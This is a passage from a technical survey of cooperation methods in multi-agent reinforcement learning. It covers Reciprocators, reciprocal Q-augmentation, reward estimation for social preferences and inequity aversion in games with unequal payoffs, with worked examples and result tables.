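A reciprocating agent treats others according to how they behave. Eccles and colleagues built this as niceness matching, in which an agent estimates how much its own behaviour and another agent's each raise or lower the other's future reward, and earns more the closer the two estimates are. In a later approach, the agent records how another agent has affected its own return, and is rewarded for returning benefit for benefit and harm for harm. If these responses are large and prompt enough, a partner that learns only from its own reward will get more reward by cooperating.

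Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) built agents of this kind, called Reciprocators, in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*. They argue that preferences such as inequity aversion restrain the agents that have them but can't regulate a selfish partner. Envious agents with a fining beam are an exception. The influence reward does encourage an agent to affect what others do, but it doesn't depend on whether they end up better or worse off.

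### One agent's effect on another's return

Let Qⱼ(s, a) be the return that agent j can expect when the agents take the joint action a in state s. Agent i's value influence on j is

VIᵢ→ⱼ = Qⱼ(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′)·Qⱼ(s, a with i's action replaced by a′)

where the sum runs over all of i's possible actions a′, and πᵢ(a′) is how likely i is to take each one. The comparison is the same as in the influence reward, between what i did and what it usually does, but the result is in units of j's reward.

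In one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, if j cooperates, it gets 3 when i cooperates and 0 when i defects. If i cooperates half the time, j's average return is 1.5, so i's influence is +1.5 when it cooperates and −1.5 when it defects. If i cooperates 90% of the time, the average is 2.7 and the influences are +0.3 and −2.7. A reliable partner is therefore credited with little benefit each time it cooperates and with much greater harm when it occasionally defects, and a partner that always cooperates has no measured influence.

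The Reciprocator learns these quantities with two networks. One predicts returns from the state and everyone's actions, and the other makes the same prediction without seeing i's action, which gives the usual return. Zhou and colleagues update these estimates only periodically, using stored experience from earlier episodes. If the estimates followed the partner's latest behaviour too closely, new defection could count as normal almost at once.

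### The influence balance

An agent can't always respond immediately. In Coins, for example, there may be no coin within reach. The Reciprocator r therefore keeps a running balance with each partner i:

B(t) = B(t − 1) + VIᵢ→ᵣ − VIᵣ→ᵢ

The balance is positive if the partner has given more than it has received. Subtracting the Reciprocator's own influence moves the balance back toward zero as it returns benefit or harm. Without that term, the Reciprocator could keep rewarding or punishing a partner for one early act.

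The reciprocal reward at step t is the balance so far multiplied by the Reciprocator's present influence on its partner:

B(t − 1)·VIᵣ→ᵢ

The agent learns from its extrinsic reward plus this product multiplied by a weight, which was 5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 1 in Coins. The table shows the four combinations with a weight of 1, assuming the partner does nothing unusual on the same step.

| Past treatment | Balance before | Present response | Reciprocal reward | Balance after |
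|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | +2 | Helps (+1) | +2 | +1 |
| Good | +2 | Harms (−1) | −2 | +3 |
| Bad | −2 | Helps (+1) | −2 | −3 |
| Bad | −2 | Harms (−1) | +2 | −1 |

The reward needs both factors. If it were only the agent's influence, the agent would help everyone, however they had behaved. The balance doesn't depend on what the agent does now, so the agent couldn't learn how to respond from that alone. Multiplying the two makes the balance a weight on the partner's welfare, much like a social value orientation that changes with experience. The agent is altruistic toward a partner that has treated it well, spiteful toward one that has treated it badly, and indifferent when they are even.

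Under this formula, a Reciprocator with a balance of +2 earns 2 for its first helpful act, 1 for its second and nothing for its third, which takes the balance to −1. It would then gain by harming the partner. Its own harmful acts also count as debts. If it harms a partner by 1 when they are even, it gets no reciprocal reward, but the balance rises to +1 and helping the partner then earns 1. An agent could therefore collect reward by alternately harming and helping a partner that did nothing.

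The product also grows with the square of the game's payoffs. Doubling every payoff doubles the extrinsic reward but quadruples the reciprocal reward, so a weight that works in one game may be far too large in another. Zhou and colleagues list their hand-picked weights as a limitation.

### Playing against learners that model learners

Zhou and colleagues compared Reciprocators with a naive learner and three opponent-shaping methods. The naive learner treats its opponent as part of the environment, while opponent-shaping methods try to influence how the other agent learns. LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) calculates how its behaviour will change the opponent's next update. M-MAML learns a starting policy that takes both players' later updates into account. M-FOS (Model-Free Opponent Shaping) trains over successive full training runs to learn how its opponents learn.

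The first test was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation scores −1 per round and mutual defection −2. The players learned from an exact formula for their expected scores instead of from sampled games.

| Opponent | Reciprocator's score | Opponent's score | Naive learner's score | Opponent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.03 | −1.06 | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | −1.05 | −1.08 | −1.52 | −1.30 |
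| M-MAML | −1.05 | −1.13 | −1.28 | −1.25 |
| M-FOS | −1.06 | −0.98 | −1.88 | −0.65 |

The Reciprocator came close to full cooperation with every opponent, and two Reciprocators scored −1.06 each. M-FOS gained only a small advantage over the Reciprocator but exploited the naive learner heavily. The Reciprocator achieved these results with ordinary reinforcement learning, while LOLA needs its opponent's parameters or gradients (or a model of them) and M-FOS needs thousands of practice runs against opponents it can reset.

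When the agents played sampled games of 32 rounds, the Reciprocator again taught a naive learner to cooperate, but its own cooperation rate rose and fell. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how they measure influence. Once the learner cooperates predictably, its influence falls to zero and the reciprocal reward fades. The Reciprocator then exploits the learner for extrinsic reward. That brings a reciprocal penalty, the learner begins to defect again, and the Reciprocator returns to cooperation.

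In Coins, a naive learner facing a Reciprocator took a larger share of coins in its own colour than one facing M-FOS, and both players ended with positive rewards. M-FOS mostly reached the coins first, leaving the learner few to collect. Two Reciprocators averaged about 8 points per 32 steps, compared with about 2 reported for LOLA when it has to model its opponent. But Coins is a weak test of whether an agent can track past benefit and harm, because board positions often reveal what a player has just done. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this, and they tested only two-player games.

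An independent test was less favourable. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) entered Reciprocators in tournaments against their own method and several others. They first checked whether a Reciprocator could lead a naive learner to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It failed in all eight runs with the formula printed in Zhou and colleagues' paper but succeeded in all eight with their released code, so Lee and colleagues used the code.

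In their Prisoner's Dilemma tournament, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the Reciprocator finished seventh of nine. It averaged 1.64 points per round, about the same as the naive learner, while the winner averaged 2.18. Every opponent earned more than the Reciprocator when they met. Even the naive learner averaged 1.93 against the Reciprocator's 1.08, although the Reciprocator had access to the other player's policy and payoffs and played 2,048 practice matches before each update.

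The tournament scored all 50 matches of each pairing, so the scores included any reward lost while teaching a partner as well as the eventual result. This may partly explain why they differed from the original scores. The Reciprocator also came last in Lee and colleagues' version of Coins, but those pairings lasted only 16 episodes, and in the original experiments the effect took about 25 episodes to appear.

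Reciprocators did better with each other, ranking second of five methods when each method played a copy of itself in four games. But they did worst of all in Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium. These results support the claim that Reciprocators can cooperate with each other in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but leave more doubt about whether Reciprocators resist exploitation while a partner is still learning.

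### Reciprocal Q-Augmentation

A Reciprocator observes its partner's rewards, but the two-player method in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) uses only the agent's own rewards. It alters the values the agent uses to choose its actions and leaves the reward unchanged.

The agent learns Q(own action, other's action), the return it can expect from each pair of actions in the current state. It also learns a model of its opponent. One part of the model summarises the opponent's recent behaviour, and another predicts how the opponent would respond to each action the agent might take. Training makes the predictions more accurate and discourages abrupt changes in the summary between steps.

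To estimate the other player's return, the agent imagines swapping seats. It looks up what it would itself expect if it had taken the other's predicted action and the other had taken its own. The cooperative value adds this estimate, and the defecting value subtracts it:

Q_C = Q(own, other's) + α·Q(other's predicted, own)

Q_D = Q(own, other's) − α·Q(other's predicted, own)

The weight α can differ between the two. The agent learns one policy from each value. The cooperative policy is trained to raise both players' returns, and the adversarial policy is trained to raise the agent's own return while lowering the other player's.

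Morri and colleagues used a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. In a single round where the agent predicts that the other player will cooperate, cooperating has a cooperative value of 3 + 3α. Defecting has a value of 4, because the agent gets 4 and would get 0 in the other player's position. Cooperating is therefore better if α is above 1/3. If the agent predicts defection, cooperating is worth 4α and defecting 1 + α, which gives the same threshold. When α is above 1/3, the cooperative policy cooperates with everyone, so it is easy to exploit.

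The agent therefore switches policies. At each step it calculates a shortfall δ, which is the value it would expect if the other player followed the agent's own cooperative policy, minus the value after what the other player actually did. It then updates a running sum:

G(t) = max(0, G(t − 1) + δ)

When G passes a threshold, the agent uses its defecting policy for K steps, sets G back to zero and returns to cooperation. Suppose the cooperative policy in the same game cooperates 90% of the time. The agent expects 2.7 when it cooperates, so a defection adds 2.7 to G and a cooperative move subtracts 0.3. With a threshold of 5, two defections in a row trigger punishment, and it takes nine cooperative moves to cancel a single defection. G can't fall below zero, so a partner can't build up credit for future defections.

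### Exploitation and induced cooperation

Morri and colleagues first paired agents that used only the cooperative policy. These agents reached the highest possible joint return in the Prisoner's Dilemma, in Stag Hunt and in the Traveler's Dilemma, where two players each name a number from 2 to 10 and gain by naming the lower one. The agents outperformed six standard algorithms, including one trained on the players' total reward. The method also worked when the two players had different payoffs, though it requires them to have the same actions and the same ranking of outcomes.

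Against a selfish PPO learner, the cooperative policy alone did badly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it earned 0.7 points per round while the PPO learner earned 3.7. Adding the switching rule changed the joint return as follows:

| Game | Highest possible | Two PPO learners | PPO with a pre-trained switching agent | PPO with a switching agent still learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
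| Stag Hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

In this Prisoner's Dilemma, a total near 6 is possible only if both players cooperate almost all the time, because the total is 4 when one exploits the other. The switching agent therefore stopped the exploitation and induced cooperation in a learner that would otherwise have defected. The result in the last column is more impressive because those agents had no earlier training. But the PPO learner could discover that cooperation earned it more reward, so these results don't show how much the agent would lose to an opponent that never changed its behavior.

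The rule helped less in CleanUp-Lite, a two-player version of Cleanup on a 4 × 5 grid, where a player can zap the other out of action for five rounds. Two PPO learners had a joint return of 14. Replacing one with a switching agent raised this to 16, and replacing it with an agent that always used the cooperative policy raised it to 18, although the ranges overlap. The PPO learner cleaned somewhat more when it faced the switching agent. However, attempted zaps during training averaged 60,000 with the switching agent, compared with 31,000 with the always-cooperative agent. Zapping a partner in Cleanup also stops it from cleaning, so punishment reduces the benefit of cooperation.

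### What each method returns

The table compares these two methods with the niceness matching of Eccles and colleagues.

| | Niceness matching | Reciprocators | Reciprocal Q-Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent returns | A similar level of help or harm | Help or harm, according to what is still owed | Cooperation, or a fixed spell of defection |
| Over what period | Recent behaviour, with older acts counting less | A running balance that doesn't fade | A running sum of shortfalls, then K steps of punishment |
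| What it observes of the other | States and actions | States, actions and rewards | States and actions |
| Must the players be alike? | Yes | No | Same actions and ranking of outcomes |
| Most players in an experiment | 5 | 2 | 2 |

Agents that don't observe the other player's rewards have to assume that the players are alike, because they judge how their actions affect the other player by how similar actions would affect them. Reciprocators can estimate their effect on a partner directly. Morri and colleagues say their agent doesn't need access to the other player's policy, but one of their training formulas averages over that policy, so the agent would have to know or estimate it.

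### Retaliation after a mistake

If an agent wrongly concludes that its partner has harmed it, it may retaliate, which gives the partner a real reason to retaliate in turn. Two players using tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, can fall into this pattern after one accidental defection and take turns exploiting each other.

A Reciprocator's balance is vulnerable to the same problem. If two Reciprocators estimate everything correctly, their balances are equal and opposite, so when one returns the net benefit or harm it has received, both balances go to zero. Suppose A wrongly records a harm of 1 when they are even. A's balance is now −1 and B's is 0. A harms B by 1, which brings A's balance to 0 and B's to −1. B then harms A by 1, which returns the balances to −1 and 0. The two balances always add up to −1, so at least one agent has a reason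 to retaliate. If A had wrongly recorded a benefit instead, the two would exchange favours endlessly.

Learning might break the cycle of retaliation, since an agent can lose more extrinsic reward by retaliating than it gains in reciprocal reward. Niceness matching limits the damage by gradually discounting past actions. The Reciprocator's balance has no such discount. If both agents defect so regularly that their measured influence falls to zero, the balances stop changing, and an agent with a negative balance would then be penalised for starting to cooperate.

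Two switching agents could have a similar feud. Suppose each defection adds 3 to the running sum, the threshold is 5 and punishment lasts ten steps. If A starts punishing by mistake, B sees two defections and starts its own punishment on the third step. A returns to cooperation on step 11, but B still has two steps of punishment left. Those two defections push A over the threshold, so A starts punishing again and the cycle continues.

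False alarms are also likely. If the other player follows the same cooperative policy as the agent, and that policy is at all random, δ varies around an average of zero. A sum that wanders at random and can't fall below zero will eventually pass any threshold. Engineers who use this kind of sum to detect faults usually subtract a small allowance at each step to make false alarms rarer, but this formula doesn't include one.

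Neither paper adds errors to the estimates or counts false alarms to test these risks. Morri and colleagues' paired agents used only the cooperative policy, and their switching agents faced only PPO learners, so the experiments don't show what happens when two switching agents meet.

Older experiments show how much such errors can lower scores. In the game Coins, Lerer and Peysakhovich tested an agent called Grim, which defects for the rest of the game after any departure from the cooperative policy it expects. Two Grim agents scored 2 each, the same as two agents that grabbed every coin, because each soon mistook a harmless move for defection. Agents that judged moves by their effect on reward, and punished only when the partner's total gain passed a threshold, scored 63 each, close to the 68 that full cooperators scored.

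A higher threshold tolerates more errors but lets a partner cheat more. Harsher punishment deters more cheating but makes false alarms more harmful. Lerer and Peysakhovich also warn that small biases in a learned value estimate can add up over many steps. They avoided this by simulating what would have happened after each possible move, which requires a model of the game. Both newer methods instead rely on learned estimates.

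Another safeguard is to limit the response. The reciprocity rule in *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a set of test environments, compares a partner's action with its recent average and passes the difference through a function that levels off, which caps the reaction to even a huge error. By default, the average covers only the previous step. If a partner's contribution drops from 5 to 3 and stays there, the agent registers a loss of 2 once and no loss after that. This prevents prolonged retaliation, but it also lets a partner keep contributing less with hardly any punishment.

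## What each agent must be able to observe

An ordinary independent learner needs only its own observations, actions and reward. The methods described so far also give it information about the other agents during training:

| Method | What an agent receives about the others | Includes their rewards? |
|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion | Each agent's smoothed reward | Yes |
| Social value orientation | The average of their smoothed rewards | Yes |
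| Influence, original version | Their policies | No |
| Influence, with a learned model | Their actions | No |
| Niceness matching | Their states and actions | No |
| Reciprocators | The full state of the game, their actions and their rewards | Yes |

Inequity aversion compares an agent's reward with each of the others', so it needs every individual reward. Hughes and colleagues also let their agents observe the smoothed rewards during play, so the agents still rely on them after training. McKee and colleagues' SVO agents need only the average of the others' rewards. If an agent has 4 points and two others have 0 and 8, inequity aversion penalises it for both envy and guilt, while SVO treats the others as if they had 4 each. An SVO agent could therefore work from a published group total, but in a group of two, that total would reveal the other agent's exact reward.

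The learned model that Jaques and colleagues gave their influence agents needs only the others' actions, including those of agents out of view.

A niceness-matching agent must observe other agents' states as well as their actions, because it learns how another agent's action in a given state affects its own later reward. Eccles and colleagues consider this reasonable because there is evidence that the human brain automatically infers others' states and actions. Zhou and colleagues' Reciprocators need the most information.

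### Why other agents' rewards are hard to observe

In a simulation, one program calculates every agent's reward and can easily share it with the other agents. Outside one, a reward is a number inside one agent's training process. Mohamed and colleagues point out that people can't see how rewarding an experience is for someone else, and that self-driving cars from different manufacturers have no reason to report their objectives to one another. *Fairness over Equality* adds that information about other agents' rewards is often unavailable once agents are in use.

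If agents were asked to report their own rewards, a selfish agent could gain by reporting less than it had earned, because a guilty agent does more for others when they seem poor.

Methods still commonly assume that agents can observe each other's rewards, though. Wei and colleagues use other agents' rewards both in their own method and in the inequity-averse agents they compare it with.

An agent could instead try to infer another agent's rewards through inverse reinforcement learning, which works out what reward would explain the other agent's behaviour. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) dismisses this method as too complex and slow for this purpose.

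More simply, an agent can use its own experience to estimate what others experience. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) trained a simulated robot that shared a room with a cat, where either could harm the other in a collision. At each step, the robot estimated the reward it would expect if it swapped places with the cat. It then chose actions using a weighted average of this estimate and its own expected reward.

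The more weight the robot gave to the cat's position, the less often it harmed the cat. It also learned more slowly, because a harmed cat left the room, which removed the only source of danger. Bussmann and colleagues built the swapped view by hand, and the robot could imagine the cat's position even when the cat was out of sight.

*EMOTE* (2023) replaces the hand-built swap with a learned one. When another agent acts, the learner constructs a situation in which it would have chosen the same action, and uses its own expected rewards in that situation as an estimate of the other agent's.

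### Estimating others' rewards from one's own

Mohamed and colleagues use a similar idea to supply the missing input to standard social preferences. During training, each agent receives every agent's observations and actions but only its own reward. The agents share no networks and exchange no messages, and after training each acts on its own observations alone. The estimate works as follows:

1. The agent trains a model to predict its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next.
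2. It applies the model to each step that another agent takes. If moving onto an apple has earned it 1 point, it predicts 1 point when another agent does the same.
3. It adds these predictions into a smoothed reward for each of the others, as inequity-averse agents do with true rewards.
4. It uses the smoothed rewards in an ordinary social preference.

The researchers call the results self-referenced social preferences. They tested three: inequity aversion, the weighted form of SVO, and plain benevolence, which adds a multiple of the others' average smoothed reward to the agent's own.

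The method can recover another agent's reward only if the game rewards all agents for the same events in the same way. The rewarded event must also be visible in what the other agent observed and did, and it must resemble something the observing agent has experienced itself. An agent that spends all its time cleaning could forget how much reward an apple gives, so each agent stores up to 2,048 of its own rewarded steps and keeps training its model on them. The social preference stays off for the first 20,000 steps while the model learns.

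Even with an accurate model, an inequity-averse agent can misjudge inequity if rewards involve chance. Suppose an agent has 1 point and another agent's action is equally likely to earn 0 or 2. The model predicts the average, 1, so the agent sees no gap, although one of them will always be ahead.

The method drops the unrealistic requirement that agents see each other's rewards, but each agent still receives what the others observe, as if it had access to their cameras. This is also unrealistic, because a robot watching another robot would see it only from outside and only when it was nearby. Niceness matching also requires access to the other agents' observations.

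### In the reward or in the policy update

A social preference can enter learning in two places. One is the reward, as in the original methods, where the agent adds a term for the preference to what it earns.

The other is the weight on each policy update, which is the action's score. It measures how much better or worse things went than the agent expected, over the current step and later ones, with later steps counting progressively less. In the update version, an agent uses its own reward model and estimates of future reward to calculate the same kind of score for other agents' steps. It then combines these with the scores for its own steps.

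Suppose an agent cleans the river and its own score is −0.5, while the other agents' scores average +0.3. With a benevolence weight of 2, the total is −0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.1, so the agent becomes slightly more likely to clean. The weighting changes neither the agent's reward nor the way it learns to estimate future reward.

Inequity aversion works less naturally in the update. An agent that is ahead gives more weight to the poorer agent's score and less to its own, while one that is behind gives the richer agent's score a negative weight. An agent loses no points just for being ahead, so it has no reason to close the gap. In the reward version, it loses points for being ahead and can learn to avoid that loss.

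### Counting expected income

A smoothed reward covers only past income, so an agent that has just cleaned the river looks poor although apples are about to grow. The reward version can include a look-ahead term to correct this. If agent i's smoothed reward for agent j is e, its adjusted figure is

x = e + γ·V·(1 − γ)/(1 − γλ)

where V is the future reward that agent i would expect in agent j's new position. The fraction puts past and future income on the same scale. With γ = 0.99 and γλ = 0.95, it equals 0.2.

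Suppose an eater has a smoothed reward of 4 and a cleaner has 0. If the eater expects 5 points of future reward from its own position and 20 from the cleaner's, the look-ahead adds about 1 to the eater's reward and 4 to the cleaner's, so the gap falls from 4 to about 1. If it expected the same from both positions, the gap would stay at 4. The look-ahead narrows the gap only to the extent that the eater expects more future reward from the cleaner's position than from its own.

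The term also helps agents start learning in games where nobody has earned a reward yet. Every agent's smoothed reward stays at zero until then, but an agent may already expect more reward from some positions than from others.

With benevolence, the look-ahead lowered the collective return in Cleanup by about 300 apples. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the look-ahead rewards an agent for benefits the others haven't yet received.

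### Escape Room and the cost of the lever

The first test was Escape Room, a game in which each agent chooses to stay put, pull a lever or go to the door. An agent loses 1 point each time it pulls. With five agents, the door opens if at least three pull on the same step, and everyone at the door gets 10 points. An episode lasts at most five steps. The best possible total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17, with two agents at the door and three pulling.

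A selfish agent never gains by pulling, but a benevolent agent can, depending on what the others are doing. If two agents are already pulling and the other two are at the door, a third puller loses 1 point but raises the average reward of the other four by 5, so a benevolence weight above 0.2 is enough to make pulling worthwhile. If nobody else is pulling, the agent loses 1 point without raising the others' reward.

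The table shows the collective return in each of the three games, averaged over eight runs. Escape Room and Cleanup have five agents, and Harvest has seven. In the column where the reward uses estimates, only inequity aversion uses the look-ahead.

| Game | Preference | True rewards | Estimates in the reward | Estimates in the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape Room | Benevolence | 17.0 | 0.0 | 15.7 |
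| Escape Room | SVO | 14.9 | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| Escape Room | Inequity aversion | 17.0 | 17.0 | 0.0 |
| Cleanup | Benevolence | 1,530 | 1,512 | 1,286 |
| Cleanup | SVO | 1,405 | 1,357 | 1,205 |
| Cleanup | Inequity aversion | 964 | 1,353 | 590 |
| Harvest | Benevolence | 657 | −1,604 | 416 |
| Harvest | SVO | 744 | 280 | 213 |
| Harvest | Inequity aversion | −1,935 | 271 | 212 |

Selfish agents scored −0.3, 248 and 211 in the three games.

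In Escape Room, inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards reached the best possible total in every run, and benevolent agents came close with the update version. SVO did worse there because the update limits how much weight an agent can give the others. An agent with an angle θ and a weight α gives the others α·sin θ/(1 + α·cos θ) times as much weight as itself. With the values used here, θ = 60° and α = 5, this ratio is 1.24, and at 60° no α could raise it above 1.73, while the benevolent agents gave the others a weight of 3.

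At least one self-referenced method reached the best total in every group size from two to twelve. But of the 16 variants tested, only two or three did so in groups of three or more. Benevolence in the update also weakened as groups grew, and it achieved nothing with twelve agents. It averages the scores of all the other agents, so each one counts for less in a larger group.

### A ledger for sharing the lever

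In every successful group of five, the same three agents pulled the lever and lost a point each in every episode, while the other two collected 10. True rewards didn't prevent this. A single episode of this game can't be fair, but the agents could take turns across episodes.

Mohamed and colleagues therefore gave each agent a standing ledger, a running average of everyone's estimated return per episode. An agent that has been ahead over many episodes has its positive rewards reduced by

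κ·a/(a + c)

of their value. Here a is its average lead over the others (counting zero for anyone who has done better), κ sets the strength, and c is a scale made from the size of the agents' returns.

Suppose two agents have averaged 10 points each and the other three have averaged −1. For each of the two, the lead is a = 33/4 = 8.25 and the scale is c = 10 + 13/4 = 13.25, so a/(a + c) is 0.38. With κ = 1, leaving through the door is worth about 6.2 points to them instead of 10. With κ = 4, they each lose about 5.3 points by leaving. The three that have been pulling the lever still get the full 10 for leaving.

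Adding the ledger with κ = 1 to inequity-averse agents led them to share the lever in all eight runs. The poorest agent went from losing 1 point per episode to gaining 1.27, but the group's total fell from 17 to 13.1.

The loss came from poor coordination. Each agent pulled on the first step with probability 0.35, apparently independently of the others. Exactly three would then pull in 10 × 0.35³ × 0.65² = 18% of episodes, which matches the observed rate. If fewer pull, the door stays shut, and if more pull, the extra agents lose reward without helping.

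Letting agents see their own standing hardly helped, and neither did replacing their private records with a single accurate one. The agents knew enough about who had contributed in the past but had no way to agree on who should contribute this time.

When the ledger operated from the start, it penalised the first agent to earn anything, which stopped cooperation from forming. It was therefore switched on only after some agent had begun to average more than 2 points per episode. In Cleanup, where the work is continuous, tests of 24 ledger settings showed no clear improvement.

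### Cleanup, where estimates can beat true rewards

In Cleanup, benevolent and SVO agents collected nearly as much with estimates in the reward as with true rewards. Inequity-averse agents collected 40% more with estimates, but this comparison isn't quite fair because only the agents with estimates had look-ahead. Without it, they collected about half as much, which is less than the 964 collected with true rewards.

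The advantage also varied with group size. In groups of three, inequity-averse agents collected 820 with true rewards and 664 with estimates and the look-ahead. In groups of seven, they collected 345 with true rewards, 1,006 with estimates and the look-ahead, and 1,069 with estimates alone. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that true rewards make each gap look larger than it is, which would matter more in larger groups. But in the groups of seven, the agents with estimates also had a stronger guilt penalty.

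The totals don't show the large differences in how the groups shared the apples. Benevolent agents with true rewards had the highest total, but their poorest agent earned nothing. The two poorest did 96% of the cleaning, while the richest ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing. With estimates in the reward, the poorest benevolent agent again earned nothing. In the update version it earned 83, although the two poorest still did 89% of the cleaning.

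Earnings were much fairer with inequity aversion in the reward. The poorest agent earned 252, close to the average of 271. This is the best result in the study for a designer who cares about how a group divides its work, although the total was about 12% below the highest.

### Why Harvest is the exception

In Harvest, true rewards gave clearly higher totals than estimated ones for benevolence and SVO, partly because the estimates were weaker. The reward model was too slow to learn directly from the large image observations, so it relied on image features that the agent had learned for choosing actions. The 50-point fine also dominated the model's training, which made the 1-point reward for an apple harder to learn.

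Adding benevolence to the update still nearly doubled the total, from 211 for selfish agents to 416. The benevolent agents ate their apples at step 195 on average, compared with step 46 for selfish agents. According to Mohamed and colleagues, when an agent strips a patch, it expects less future reward from the other agents' positions. Their scores become negative, and the agent becomes less likely to strip a patch again.

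The other gains are less convincing. Control agents, whose reward included an extra multiple of their own income and nothing about anyone else, collected 302 apples. That was more than self-referenced agents collected with SVO or inequity aversion in the reward, so the extra apples from those two preferences are not evidence that the agents cared about the others. The poorest control agent also earned 31, compared with 8.5 under benevolence in the update.

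When agents used true rewards, benevolence divided the points unequally, with one agent taking about 560 of the 657. With nine agents instead of seven, almost every method with a social preference ended with a large negative total, whether it used true rewards or estimates.

Across the three games, inequity aversion worked best when placed in the reward. Benevolence was safer in the update, though agents collected more in Cleanup when it was in the reward. The researchers tuned each method separately, so the methods also differ in their weights and learning settings, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of placement.

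### When agents see only part of the map

In these tests, every agent could see the whole map. Mohamed and colleagues then limited the agents to the 15 × 15 view used in the original experiments and retrained them for longer. During training, each agent still received the others' observations, but these now showed parts of the map that it might never have seen itself.

Benevolence in the update still worked. In Cleanup, agents using it collected about 1,280, as before, and 1,725 when they had a memory of earlier steps. Benevolent agents with true rewards collected about 1,900 without memory and 2,196 with it, but again left their poorest agent with nothing. In Harvest, the self-referenced agents collected 646 without memory and 482 with it, while selfish agents without memory collected 187.

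Inequity aversion in the reward, the fairest method with a full view, collected nothing in Cleanup without memory and about 400 with it. The reward estimates weren't the cause, because their correlation with the true rewards stayed at 0.98 or higher. The problem was the look-ahead, as two further tests confirmed:

| Inequity-averse agents in Cleanup, partial view, no memory | Without look-ahead | With look-ahead |
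|---|---|---|
| Estimated rewards | 111 | 0 |
| True rewards | 573 | 0 |

An agent that sees only a small window around itself can still recognise that another agent has eaten an apple. Judging the other agent's prospects is much harder if the window doesn't show the river or the rest of the orchard. In the update version, errors in this judgement only add noise to the scores.

Removing the look-ahead restored only a little cooperation among the agents with estimates. These agents kept the weights chosen for playing with the look-ahead, while the agents with true rewards had weights tuned for playing without it. The difference between 111 and 573 may therefore be partly due to tuning.

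### When agents value apples differently

The last experiment broke the assumption that all agents earn the same reward for the same event. Two of the five agents in Cleanup got 2 points per apple and the others got 1. Each agent still judged the others by its own reward.

Suppose one agent of each kind eats ten apples. The first earns 20 points and the second earns 10. But the first estimates that both have 20, and the second estimates that both have 10, so neither detects any inequality. Self-referenced inequity aversion should therefore lead agents to share apples equally, even though their rewards differ.

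With inequity aversion in the reward, all five agents ate nearly the same number of apples, and the two that valued apples more ended up with about twice the return. The poorest agent still earned more than with true rewards, 224 instead of 117. The update version also helped the poorest agent, which earned 101 instead of 1 under benevolence and 121 instead of 16 under SVO.

Agents that knew the true rewards didn't correct for the difference either. The two that valued apples more ate about as many as the others and again earned about twice as much. The experiment therefore can't show how much harm a wrong estimate does. A better test would give agents with true rewards a strong guilt penalty, so that they had a reason to act on the difference.

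The problem would be more serious if agents were rewarded for different events. If one agent earned points for apples and another for cleaning, the first would never have been rewarded for cleaning, so its model would estimate the second agent's reward as zero.

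## Players with unequal payoffs

Even an agent that observes everyone's true rewards can misjudge who is cooperating. Inequity aversion and the target form of SVO both treat a gap in income as a sign that an agent has taken too much. That is reasonable if all agents earn the same for the same behaviour. But an agent that earns more per apple will be ahead even when it harvests with restraint, and it loses reward for being ahead. A poorer agent can also close the gap by reducing the richer agent's income.

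*Fairness over Equality*, by Demir, Aydın and colleagues, studies asymmetric sequential social dilemmas, which it defines as games where every agent faces a dilemma but at least two of them get different rewards from the same outcome, such as mutual cooperation. Niceness matching also works poorly in such games because it assumes that the players are alike.

People also find it harder to cooperate in unequal games. In *The Effects of Social Distance and Asymmetric Reward and Punishment*, they cooperated significantly more when rewards were symmetric. Studies disagree about which players cooperate less. Demir and colleagues cite several in which disadvantaged players defected more often. But in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, weak players cooperated more in unequal games than in equal ones, and strong players cooperated less.

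### Five extra years in prison

Demir and colleagues illustrate the problem with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which payoffs are years in prison, written as negative numbers. The second player has a previous conviction, which adds five years to every sentence that player can receive.

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| **First defects** | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

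Each player still gains a year by defecting, whatever the other does. But the second player's best outcome (−5) is worse than the first player's worst (−3). So a comparison of raw payoffs makes the second player look like the victim even when it exploits the first.

Inequity aversion makes this worse. The second player is always behind, so only the envy weight α affects it. Defecting raises its payoff by one year and narrows the gap by three, so its advantage from defecting rises from 1 to 1 + 3α. The first player is always ahead, so only the guilt weight β affects it. Cooperating lowers its payoff by one year but narrows the gap by three, so if β is above 1/3, it cooperates whatever the other player does. With α = 1 and β = 0.6, the only equilibrium is for the first player to cooperate and the second to defect. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the same weights made mutual cooperation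 an equilibrium.

The correction is to place each payoff within that player's own range:

(payoff − worst payoff) / (best payoff − worst payoff)

The first player's range runs from −3 to 0 and the second's from −8 to −5, which gives:

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | 0.67, 0.67 | 0, 1 |
| **First defects** | 1, 0 | 0.33, 0.33 |

Two cooperators now look equal, and an exploiter looks better off than its victim. Demir and colleagues use these corrected figures only to calculate the penalty, so the players still earn their original payoffs. Exploiting a cooperator gains a player one year but adds a penalty of β, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if both players' guilt weights are above 1. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium. The guilt weight has to be larger than before because the correction shrinks the gap between exploiter and victim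 from three years to 1.

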